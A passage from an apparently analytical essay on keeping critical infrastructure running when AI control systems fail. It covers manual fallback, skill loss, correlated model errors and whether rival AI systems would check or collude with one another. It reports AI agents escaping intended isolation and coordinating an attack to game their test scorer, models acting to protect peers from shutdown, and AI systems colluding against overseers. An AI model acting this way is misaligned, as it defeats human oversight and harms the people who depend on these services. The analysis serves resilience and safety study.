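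But they couldn't disable the hand controls at the substations. Crews travelled to the sites, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers. Power was back everywhere within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Two months later, however, the companies were still running their networks with constraints.

This was a favourable case because the outage was small by national standards, the heavy equipment was undamaged, and the rest of the grid could still supply electricity. SANS warned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. A company that had removed the hand controls, or the crews who use them, would have had serious difficulty restoring power.

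### How Maersk shipped containers without computers

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software and wiped computers at companies around the world. One of those companies was Maersk, a Danish firm that carried nearly a fifth of the world's container freight. Its ships could still sail, but many of its port terminals had lost the files listing each container's contents and destination.

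Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He said that volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent and that people had handled the rest manually. The 20 per cent figure is his own, and he had reason to praise his staff, but the manual effort would be impressive even if volumes had fallen somewhat further.

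The journalist Andy Greenberg gave a less reassuring account in *Wired* later that year. Employees took bookings through WhatsApp and personal email accounts and taped paper documents to containers. Trucks queued outside terminals that couldn't process them. To rebuild the network, Maersk needed a copy of the data on its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. It had about 150 of these, which backed one another up, and NotPetya had wiped every one that was connected. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived.

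The 150 servers are a good example of a common-cause failure, and luck saved the last copy. Maersk's workarounds also relied on other companies' technology. WhatsApp, private email and the mobile phone networks still worked, which would be much less likely if the failure had started with a power grid or a big cloud provider.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals have better evidence on manual fallback than other services because they record how many patients die. When ransomware locks a hospital's computers, staff write notes and prescriptions by hand and carry test results between departments. They lose quick access to patients' histories, allergies and scans.

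The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Patient numbers fell by 17 to 25 per cent in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. To measure harm, the researchers looked at patients already in hospital when the attack began. This was sensible because hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, so the patients who arrive later are not comparable with the usual ones. Among those already admitted, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

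Those small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) studied the 2017 WannaCry attack on English hospitals and found no increase in deaths. Admissions at the infected hospitals fell by about 6 per cent. But the disruption lasted only about a week, and the researchers called mortality a crude measure of harm.

Hospitals can also fall back on paper partly because other hospitals take the overflow. Dameff and colleagues reported in 2023 that during a month-long attack on a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35 per cent, and the number of patients who left without seeing anyone more than doubled. If those departments had lost their computers as well, there would have been nowhere to send the ambulances.

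Some workarounds use up a limited stock. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals couldn't match patients' blood at the usual speed. They gave more people type O, which is safe for almost everyone. They could not have continued for long at that rate without more donors, and the health service soon had to appeal for type O donors across England. One patient's death was later linked partly to a long wait for a test result.

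### What improvisation can do

All of these organisations had some plan for losing their computers, even if it was a poor one. Sociologists who study disasters have found that people also cooperate well without a plan. The best-known recent case is the evacuation of Lower Manhattan by boat on 11 September 2001, which James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf describe in *American Dunkirk* (2016).

With bridges, tunnels and trains closed, hundreds of thousands of people walked to the waterfront. Ferries, tugs and tour boats began picking them up before anyone asked, and the Coast Guard then radioed for all available boats. The boats carried away perhaps 500,000 people in about nine hours. Nobody had planned an evacuation on this scale. Coast Guard officers coordinated the traffic and let captains ignore some of the usual rules, but mostly let them choose where to go.

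The captains already knew the harbour and one another, and their boats and radios worked. The task was also easy to divide, because each captain could load passengers and cross the river without knowing what the other boats were doing, and one captain's mistake would not have stopped the rest.

Restarting a power grid after a blackout is much harder to improvise, because one mistake can shut down a whole section that had been restored. Volunteers can deliver food, check on neighbours and carry messages, but they can't synchronise two generators without training. They also can't make a transformer or a month's supply of insulin.

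Kendra and Wachtendorf also studied how New York replaced its emergency operations centre, which was in a building that collapsed that afternoon. Within days, officials had set up another in a cruise-ship terminal on the Hudson. The room and its equipment were gone, but the staff had survived, and they knew which agencies had to be there and what each one did. Improvisation depends heavily on this kind of knowledge, which people mostly get by doing the job in ordinary times.

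### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes that knowledge. Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave the operators with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Taking over from automation requires more skill than running the plant normally did, because by then something has usually gone wrong. But the operators have had less practice. Their hand skills fade with disuse, and so does their ability to recall what they know about the plant. They also lose their sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an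 emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching the automation is a poor substitute for practice, since even a motivated person can watch a display closely for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

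She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. But a simulator helps only with failures its designers have thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies as well as particular responses.

Air France Flight 447 fits her description closely. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude and did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

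### How much skill do people lose?

One crash doesn't show how common the problem is. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though many rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. This suggests that people may still be able to close a breaker by hand after they have become worse at deciding which one to close.

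The most discussed recent study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. After it arrived, the doctors did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared the ones without AI from the three months before and the three months after, and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer:

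| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is about a fifth, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months is a surprisingly short time to lose that much skill.

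Part of the fall probably has another cause. The doctors did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and may have been more hurried or tired. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier rate without it, which is odd if the AI helps and only unaided skill had changed. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations, and it didn't test whether the doctors regained their skill after a few weeks without AI.

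A randomised trial from January 2026 tested learning instead. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterward, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

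Random assignment makes this the stronger design, but the study covered only one sitting and a quiz. It supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations more than her worry about experienced staff. None of these studies took place in a control room, and none shows how a grid operator would perform after ten years of supervising AI. They make it likely that people lose some skill, and that they lose the judgement needed in an emergency before they lose the routine movements.

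### What official guidance asks for

Some industrial plants already let AI operate equipment directly. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI program control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Security agencies from seven countries have since issued advice for such cases, CISA and Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. (CISA is the American cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.)

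The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before they switch to something else, to include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency plans, and to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

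It recognises Bainbridge's problem, warning that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a machine's vibration. But it does not explicitly tell companies to practise running the plant without AI, and everything in it is voluntary.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), a programme that isn't about AI, gives more demanding advice. It asks infrastructure companies to be able to cut their vital control systems off from every other network for three months and still deliver critical services. It warns that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated work that passes between those systems and other networks. A control room that rents its AI from a cloud provider would lose it on the first day, so a company that met this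 standard would have shown that it could manage without that AI.

The fuller version that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published with foreign partners in July recommends periodic tests that isolate all the vital systems together, because testing only a few could miss dependencies between them. It also advises companies to keep a paper copy of the plan and to expect competition for fuel, chemicals and outside technicians in a crisis.

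Some testing has started. CISA launched an American version in May 2026, which advises companies to practise switching to manual control. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had begun its first couple of pilot assessments of how well operators could run in isolation, although layoffs and retirements had hit the regional offices that are supposed to help. There have been tougher exercises on a small scale, such as one in 2018 in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, had utility crews try to restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while another team attacked it.

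Binding rules are less specific about fallback. The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee AI used as a safety component in electricity, water and similar services, and that the overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't prohibit full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that such policies set broad limits but rarely detail how to apply them in operation. The American standards institute NIST has only begun work on its guidance for AI in infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline the guidance's aims, including systems that fail safely, and invite suggestions.

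The official advice is broadly right, but there is little public evidence that companies could follow it. A utility can truthfully report that it has a manual procedure even if nobody on its current staff has used it.

### What could a region do with 30 per cent of its power?

Suppose a region loses the software that runs its grid, and crews working by hand can deliver 30 per cent of the usual electricity. The shares below are invented, but they are enough to show the choices:

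| Use | Normal share | Share at 30% output |
|---|---|---|
| Water and sewage | 4 | 4 |
| Hospitals and care homes | 3 | 3 |
| Telephones and internet | 5 | 3 |
| Fuel supply | 4 | 3 |
| Food storage, processing and shops | 8 | 5 |
| Emergency services and repair crews | 1 | 1 |
| Homes | 35 | 11 |
| Factories, offices and everything else | 40 | 0 |

The essential services need 19 units, which leaves 11 for homes. If operators rotate power among neighbourhoods, each home gets about seven and a half hours a day. At 25 per cent output that falls to about four hours, and at 20 per cent to 40 minutes. Below 19 per cent, operators have to cut essential services too. So a modest difference in what crews can achieve by hand makes a very large difference to how people live.

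Real grids are less flexible than the table shows, because a hospital often shares a power line with homes and shops, and the operator must supply all of them or none. In the Texas freeze of 2021, utilities meant to rotate the cuts, but the lines that served critical sites took so much of the remaining power that many homes stayed dark for days. Water is even harder to ration. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that power and transport companies can choose one customer over another when capacity falls, while water systems aren't designed for that. If the pumps deliver only 30 per cent of the usual water, pressure drops for everyone, and dirty water can leak into the pipes.

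How long the arrangement can last depends first on stocks. With the factories off, nobody is making water-treatment chemicals, medicines or spare parts. If the region has a month's supply of chlorine and can't buy more elsewhere, it has to restart a chemical plant within the month. Each unit of power that goes to a factory cuts every home's electricity by about 40 minutes a day.

The crews are the other limit. Say the company has 600 people who can operate substations by hand, and they reach 30 per cent by working 84-hour weeks, which they can't keep up for more than a few weeks. If they went back to 42 hours and output fell in proportion, it would drop to 15 per cent, less than the essential services need. To supply those services at normal hours, the company would need 760 qualified people, and to stay at 30 per cent it would need 1,200.

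It would therefore have a few weeks to find at least 160 more people. A company that had automated its substations five years earlier could probably bring back enough former staff from retirement or other jobs. One that had automated them thirty years earlier would have to train new staff, and might have few people left who could teach them.

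## Would competing AI systems check one another or fail together?

The electricity company in the last example had a few weeks to find at least 160 more people who could run substations by hand. It might not need them if it could install another supplier's AI system. Competing systems could also catch one another's faults, because a company that sells grid software gains by exposing a flaw in a rival product. And if several suppliers share the work, no single system controls all of it. A spare generator does little against a capture, but a rival system that can take over the work might let people remove one that no longer obeys them.

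The benefit of having several suppliers depends on how they divide the work. If any one of three systems can run the whole grid, the power stays on until all three fail. If each runs a third of the grid and the grid needs all three, having three suppliers makes a failure more likely. When each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost 3 per cent. Each failure starts smaller, but it may spread. Similarly, a world with many suppliers is more likely to contain at least one misaligned system, but it is less likely that all its systems are misaligned.

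Rival AI systems also have to be independent to check one another. They may make the same errors, rely on the same suppliers, or have aims that lead them to cooperate against the people they work for.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest argument that competing AI systems could check one another. He published it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and again with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

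Drexler thinks it is a mistake to picture all advanced AI systems as one side in a contest with humanity. He would divide any large task among many of them. Some would compete to propose plans, others would look for problems in the plans, and people would choose. Specialised systems would then carry out the chosen plan while others monitored the work and reported to humans. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The last column below applies these conditions to a power grid, which Drexler doesn't discuss.

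| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | AI systems running a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | Probably few |
| Refusals | The plot works without everyone | One refusal ruins it | Depends on what the one that refuses can do |
| Similarity | They share a history and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict | Similar, if developers used the same data |
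| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information passes through a few narrow channels | Controllers exchange data constantly |
| Decisions | They repeat, and others can see them | Each is a single move that others can hardly see | They repeat every few seconds |
| Knowledge of the situation | Every system has it, and knows the others do | Systems lack it | Operators could restrict it |

Drexler argues that the conditions in the "harder" column require little extra effort because developers want them anyway. Several competing systems tend to produce better answers than one, and critics with opposed objectives catch mistakes. Developers also often apply a fixed model to one problem after another, so it has no memory of earlier rounds and can't build up trust with the other systems.

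The condition about refusals probably matters most. Suppose ten systems each have a 30 per cent chance of joining a plot, and each decides independently. If a single honest system can expose the plot, all ten have to join, and the chance of that is about six in a million. But if any three can carry it out whatever the others do, the chance that enough join is 62 per cent. With only three systems, it would be under 3 per cent, so adding systems raises the risk in this case. Ten copies of one system wouldn't decide independently, and the chance that all ten join could be close to 30 per cent.

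Drexler's argument is most convincing for systems that answer questions, which are the kind he wrote about. A critic that detects a dishonest answer only has to alert a person, who can then ignore the answer. In a control room, a critic could correctly warn that a rival system is about to disconnect a major power line and still be too late. Drexler shows that some arrangements would make collusion very difficult, but not that power companies would buy them. A company looking for the cheapest reliable product might well prefer one integrated system.

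### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Systems that never collude can still fail together by making the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

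| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages measure how often a joint failure would go unnoticed, not how often two models fail at once. If two controllers recommend different wrong actions, their disagreement at least warns staff of a problem, but staff get no warning if both recommend the same one. An operator who compared two models' answers on Helm would have missed 60 per cent of their joint errors on average.

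Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on Hugging Face. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both answered wrongly, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. An operator who buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two whose errors are among the most similar.

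Kim and colleagues also tested whether one model can mark another's work. They treated the best model from each company as the judge and compared its marks with the correct answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. This is a problem for the idea that rival systems will detect one another's faults, since they are worst at detecting the faults they share.

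They then simulated a job market, a rough test of redundancy because each applicant gets many chances. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Not all of those rejections were errors, because the firms shared a job description and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it. But having 19 other firms helped a rejected applicant much less than it would have if the rankings had been unrelated.

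### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged this result in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, though Garg had also worked on the earlier paper. "Monoculture" is the usual term for AI systems that behave too much alike, and they asked what "too much" means. Two models might agree often because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, just as two students who have never met will struggle with the same exam questions.

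To allow for this, they borrowed a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = Φ(a × skill + d)

Here d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They estimated these numbers from the data, subtracted the predictions from the actual results, and checked whether the remaining errors were still correlated across models. On both leaderboards most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

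A second experiment made Jo and colleagues doubt that this result, which seemed to be good news for diversity, really was. They trained 57 small programs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, a standard type of prediction program. When they analysed the random forests alone, they found hardly any excess correlation, although the forty were very similar, because the formula classified any case that all of them failed as a hard case. The similarity showed up only after they added programs of other kinds, which got some of those cases right. Likewise, OpenAI's models looked independent of one another until the analysis included other companies' models.

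Jo and colleagues also proved that a formula with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the analyst has to decide which factors are legitimate. They concluded that the Hugging Face models do share some flaws, because the similarities left unexplained tended to be between models from the same developer or family. For Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so uniform that the test failed.

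For an operator who needs a working backup, hard questions matter as much as shared flaws. In the earlier example based on Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two separately written programs failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if every input were equally hard. Jo and colleagues' method would correctly find no excess correlation there, yet the backup failed 42 per cent of the time it was needed.

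The distinction matters more when the operator decides what to do. If a case is hard for every possible method, the operator needs better sensors or more spare capacity, not a different system. If it is hard only for language models, a simple automatic relay or an experienced engineer might handle it easily. Comparing only language models can't show which kind of case the operator faces.

### When every model learned from the same data

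AI systems share flaws partly because developers train them on much the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes how shared data affects a group of models that each perform well on average. In the worst case, a rare type of input is missing from the data. The models may all get it wrong because nothing in the data shows how to treat it, and training more models on the same data doesn't help.

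Suppose a dangerous pattern of voltages appears in one in 10,000 grid records, and every supplier trains on the same 10,000 records. The chance that the pattern is missing from all of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. If ten suppliers each collected 10,000 separate records, the chance that all ten lacked the pattern would be about one in 22,000. Pooling those 100,000 records and training every supplier on them would work equally well for this pattern. The protection comes from the additional data, so having ten suppliers adds nothing if they all use the original set.

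Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing data from errors caused by random choices during training. Another training run on the same data can fix the second kind, so several models trained on one dataset give some protection. Their results concern simple yes-or-no classification, and they constructed the missing-data case to prove a limit. The same problem is still plausible for power grids, because the worst events are rare and a new supplier has no more past disasters to learn from than the old one. Simulated disasters would help, unless every supplier used the same simulator.

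### Three forecasters worth little more than one

Running a grid involves a lot of forecasting, such as how much power people will want tonight and how much wind there will be. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations in error between pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, averaging 0.77.

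If n forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between each pair is r, averaging their forecasts reduces the random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of r = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of correlations for human forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

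The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models could have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27 per cent as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, so these leaks don't explain the result. But the check would miss a leak that reached only one or two of the models.

A bigger reservation is that part of the 0.77 must come from events that were simply hard to foresee. Two forecasters who always gave a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have an error correlation of exactly 1, however differently they reasoned. The human range also comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the comparison isn't clean. The models Spiro tested are now old, and if the pattern Kim and colleagues found has continued, newer and more accurate ones may be even more alike.

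The Metaculus community forecast much better than any of the models. It scored 0.084 and the best model scored 0.161, where 0 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The community may have had an advantage because people could revise their forecasts as news came in. The gap still suggests that human forecasters would be a more useful backup than a fourth model, though they may not be fully independent of the models. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, people's errors followed a similar pattern across topics to the models' errors, perhaps because the models learned from human writing, but this is weak evidence because it covers only five topics.

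### Shared suppliers

Competing AI systems with completely different weaknesses can still fail at the same time if they run on the same company's computers, as rival services did in the AWS outage. A utility that contracts with two AI developers may not know that both use the same cloud provider or login service.

The market looks more or less concentrated depending on what one counts. Kim and colleagues note that one Hugging Face leaderboard lists over 2,000 models. Spiro estimates that people consult about three to five major models in practice, though this is a rough count, not a market survey. Many of the 2,000 are variations on a few originals, so a utility can't use either number to determine how many independent replacements it could buy.

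There is even less choice further up the supply chain. Most of the advanced chips that run AI are made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan, whichever company designed them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Losing either company would be very serious for the industry, but the chips already in use would keep working, and governments would have months or years to respond. Cloud services and software updates are more urgent dependencies for a chokepoint function, because a cloud failure or a faulty update can disable thousands of customers within minutes.

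Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. A utility could act much sooner on its own by downloading a model, which some developers let anyone do, and keeping it on its own computers. It could then still use the model if a cloud provider failed or a supplier went bankrupt. The downloaded model might be less capable than the one the utility rents, but it would be an adequate backup if it could keep the power on.

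### How quickly could a user change provider?

Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails can change provider in a few minutes, but a control room needs longer because engineers have to connect the new system to the equipment, check how it behaves in unusual conditions and teach the operators to use it.

Testing alone could take most of a year. If a company ran 46,000 tests, as many as were run on Sizewell B's protection software, and each simulated a ten-minute grid emergency, one simulator would need about 320 days. A hundred simulators would finish in just over three days, but the company would need to have them ready before the crisis. Alternatively, it could run the rival system alongside the main one all the time and compare their recommendations. The rival could then take over almost at once, but the company would have to pay for both systems every day while using only one.

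The rival also needs enough computing power to take on new customers. Suppose the failed provider had 40 per cent of the market, and its competitors served the other 60 per cent while running at 80 per cent of capacity. They could take on another 15 per cent of the market, less than two-fifths of the failed provider's work. Essential services probably account for only a small part of that work, so the spare capacity might be ample for them if they went first. But unless someone sets the order of priority in advance, the capacity will go to whoever asks first or pays most, which could put advertising agencies ahead of water companies.

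This assumes that people are free to switch to another system. An AI system that captured the grid might also control the connections a replacement would need, and could block access to them.

### Would rivals have reasons to cooperate?

The usual objection to Drexler is that clever systems will find a way to cooperate if they would all benefit, whatever obstacles people create. A misaligned system that runs the grid and another that runs payments might have quite different goals, but both would benefit if people could no longer switch either off. Each could predict that the other had worked this out. In Christiano's comparison with a coup, the systems don't need to send messages, because they can all treat a visible crisis as the signal to act.

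This objection is strongest for a few very capable systems that understand one another well, and weaker for the fairly capable software that the chokepoint argument requires. A system that proposes a plot to an honest rival risks exposure, and it may have no reliable way to tell an honest rival from a misaligned one. Even if both want to escape human control, they may disagree about what should happen next. Copies of one system would have much less trouble colluding, since each could guess what the others would do by considering what it would do itself.

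There is some evidence that models from different companies might side with one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), critics responded that the experiment's set-up might explain the result and that the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, said the team had never claimed that the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers. Fortune (2026) reports other possible explanations, including that the models were imitating how people protect one another or were generally reluctant to cause harm.

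If an AI system that monitors another keeps quiet because it is imitating human loyalty, the operator still gets no warning. The monitor's motive therefore matters less to the operator than whether it raises the alarm. But it matters a great deal whether this happens outside staged experiments, and the critics have good reason to question that.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case of AI systems acting together happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found that they could exchange messages through a shared service for installing software. The research non-profit METR sent investigators, who published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,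 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the message board. Eventually about 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scoring of their tests worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own test to get information for the others.

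Several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion were present, including free communication, similar systems and repeated decisions that others could see. By his reasoning, the large number of agents should have made collusion harder, but it seems to have helped because the agents could divide up the work. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but the attack didn't need every agent and went ahead anyway.

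This is strong evidence that intended isolation can fail, but weak evidence about how rival systems would behave. All the agents came from OpenAI. A single unreleased model was behind most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?*. The agents were therefore closer to copies than to competitors. OpenAI had also unintentionally given many of them tests that were impossible to pass honestly, so any trick that fooled the scorer would help them all. Agents from competing companies would usually have different training, different tasks and no shared message board.

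Competing AI systems could still develop a common interest. OpenAI's agents were united by the goal of fooling the same scorer, and they didn't need to agree about anything else. If many companies used the same monitoring product, agents from rival developers would all benefit from a way around it.

The investigation also ran into the problem of AI checking AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the METR team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material because there was far too much for people to read in the time available. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. Another company's model would be a sensible second opinion because it would have no part in the incident to conceal, though it might overlook some of the same things.

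## How could a long outage become a permanent loss?

If an AI system fails and the rival systems that should have replaced it fail too, people have to live on stored supplies while they repair what they have. The breakdown causes mass death if water, food, fuel and medicine run out before the repair is finished and the affected area is too large for outsiders to help.

William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), described this race to Congress in 2008. An EMP is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that can damage electronics across a whole country. Graham said the country couldn't afford to protect everything (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). He wanted "graceful degradation" instead, meaning that a system may fail, but in a way that lets engineers restore it while people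 can still get by without it.

### How long would supplies last?

Cities would probably run short of food first. Graham agreed with a congressman that an average American city had about three days' supply. The UN's food agency usually puts world cereal stocks at about 30 per cent of a year's use, but most of that grain is far from the people who would need it.

Hospitals and water plants typically have enough diesel to run their generators for a week or so. Water plants also need deliveries of chemicals. In *When Trucks Stop, America Stops*, the American Trucking Associations, an industry body with an interest in showing how much depends on lorries, estimated that plants would run out of safe drinking water 14 to 28 days after deliveries ended. Many patients have a few weeks of pills at home, but some medicines need a refrigerator. The US drug regulator says insulin keeps for up to 28 days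 without one.

| Supply | How long it lasts without deliveries |
|---|---|
| Food in an average American city | About 3 days |
| Diesel for generators at hospitals and water plants | 7 to 10 days |
| Safe drinking water, if the pumps still work | 14 to 28 days |
| Insulin at room temperature | Up to 28 days |
| World cereal stocks | 3 to 4 months |

These supplies depend on one another, so the one that runs out first often determines how long a service can continue. A water plant with a month of chemicals and a week of diesel can pump for a week. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports, but much of that is crude oil, and refineries need electricity to turn it into diesel.

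People can make supplies last longer by using less, and any deliveries that still arrive help even more. If we measure everything in days of normal use,

endurance = stock ÷ (rate of use − rate of delivery)

Take a water plant with 21 days of chemicals:

- normal use, no deliveries: 21 ÷ 1 = 21 days
- half the normal use, no deliveries: 21 ÷ 0.5 = 42 days
- half the normal use, deliveries at 40 per cent of normal: 21 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) = 210 days
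- half the normal use, deliveries at 50 per cent: the stock never runs out

Rationing alone extends the plant's stocks by three weeks. Rationing combined with a partial recovery of deliveries extends them by more than six months, and with a slightly better recovery they never run out. So to prevent a disaster, crews running a grid by hand at reduced capacity only have to get essential deliveries up to the level of rationed use before the stocks are gone.

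Outside help counts as deliveries in this formula, so a region can survive a year without power if its neighbours keep sending enough diesel and flour.

### Replacing large transformers

The blackouts in Spain and Puerto Rico showed that repairs take far longer when equipment is wrecked. Large transformers are especially hard to replace. The US Congressional Research Service (2016) says high-voltage transformers can take over a year to make and are hard to move. Other estimates range from 12 to 24 months, and waiting times have grown in recent years as data centres and new power plants have competed for the same equipment.

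These waiting times are for a normal order of one or two transformers. Suppose a disaster destroys 300 transformers in a country with 60 spares, and factories abroad can supply 120 a year, starting a year after the order. Replacing them all would take three years. The factories could deliver sooner by postponing other customers' orders, but only if they had electricity and steel. After a worldwide loss, engineers would have to send some of the first power they restored to transformer factories.

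However, engineers could restore some of the supply well before the last replacement transformer arrived. The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* reports that high-voltage units are less than 3 per cent of American transformers but carry 60 to 70 per cent of the country's electricity. This makes them attractive targets, but it also means that a few replacements in the right places would bring back a lot of power.

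Even one year is much longer than a few days of food or a month of clean water would last. The case for a catastrophic outage therefore relies heavily on physical damage, and faulty software usually causes little of it. Graham explained the difference with the blackout of August 2003, which began when a power line in the north-eastern United States sagged into a tree. The protection circuits disconnected equipment before it could overheat, nothing was damaged, and power was back within two days. He feared EMP because it would destroy the protection circuits, leaving the transformers exposed.

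An AI system that ran both the grid and its protection could create the same problem without any nuclear weapon. A single fault might overload the transformers and disable the equipment that would have disconnected them. With simple relays that work without the AI, most software failures would cause outages short enough to recover from.

### Would 90 per cent of Americans die?

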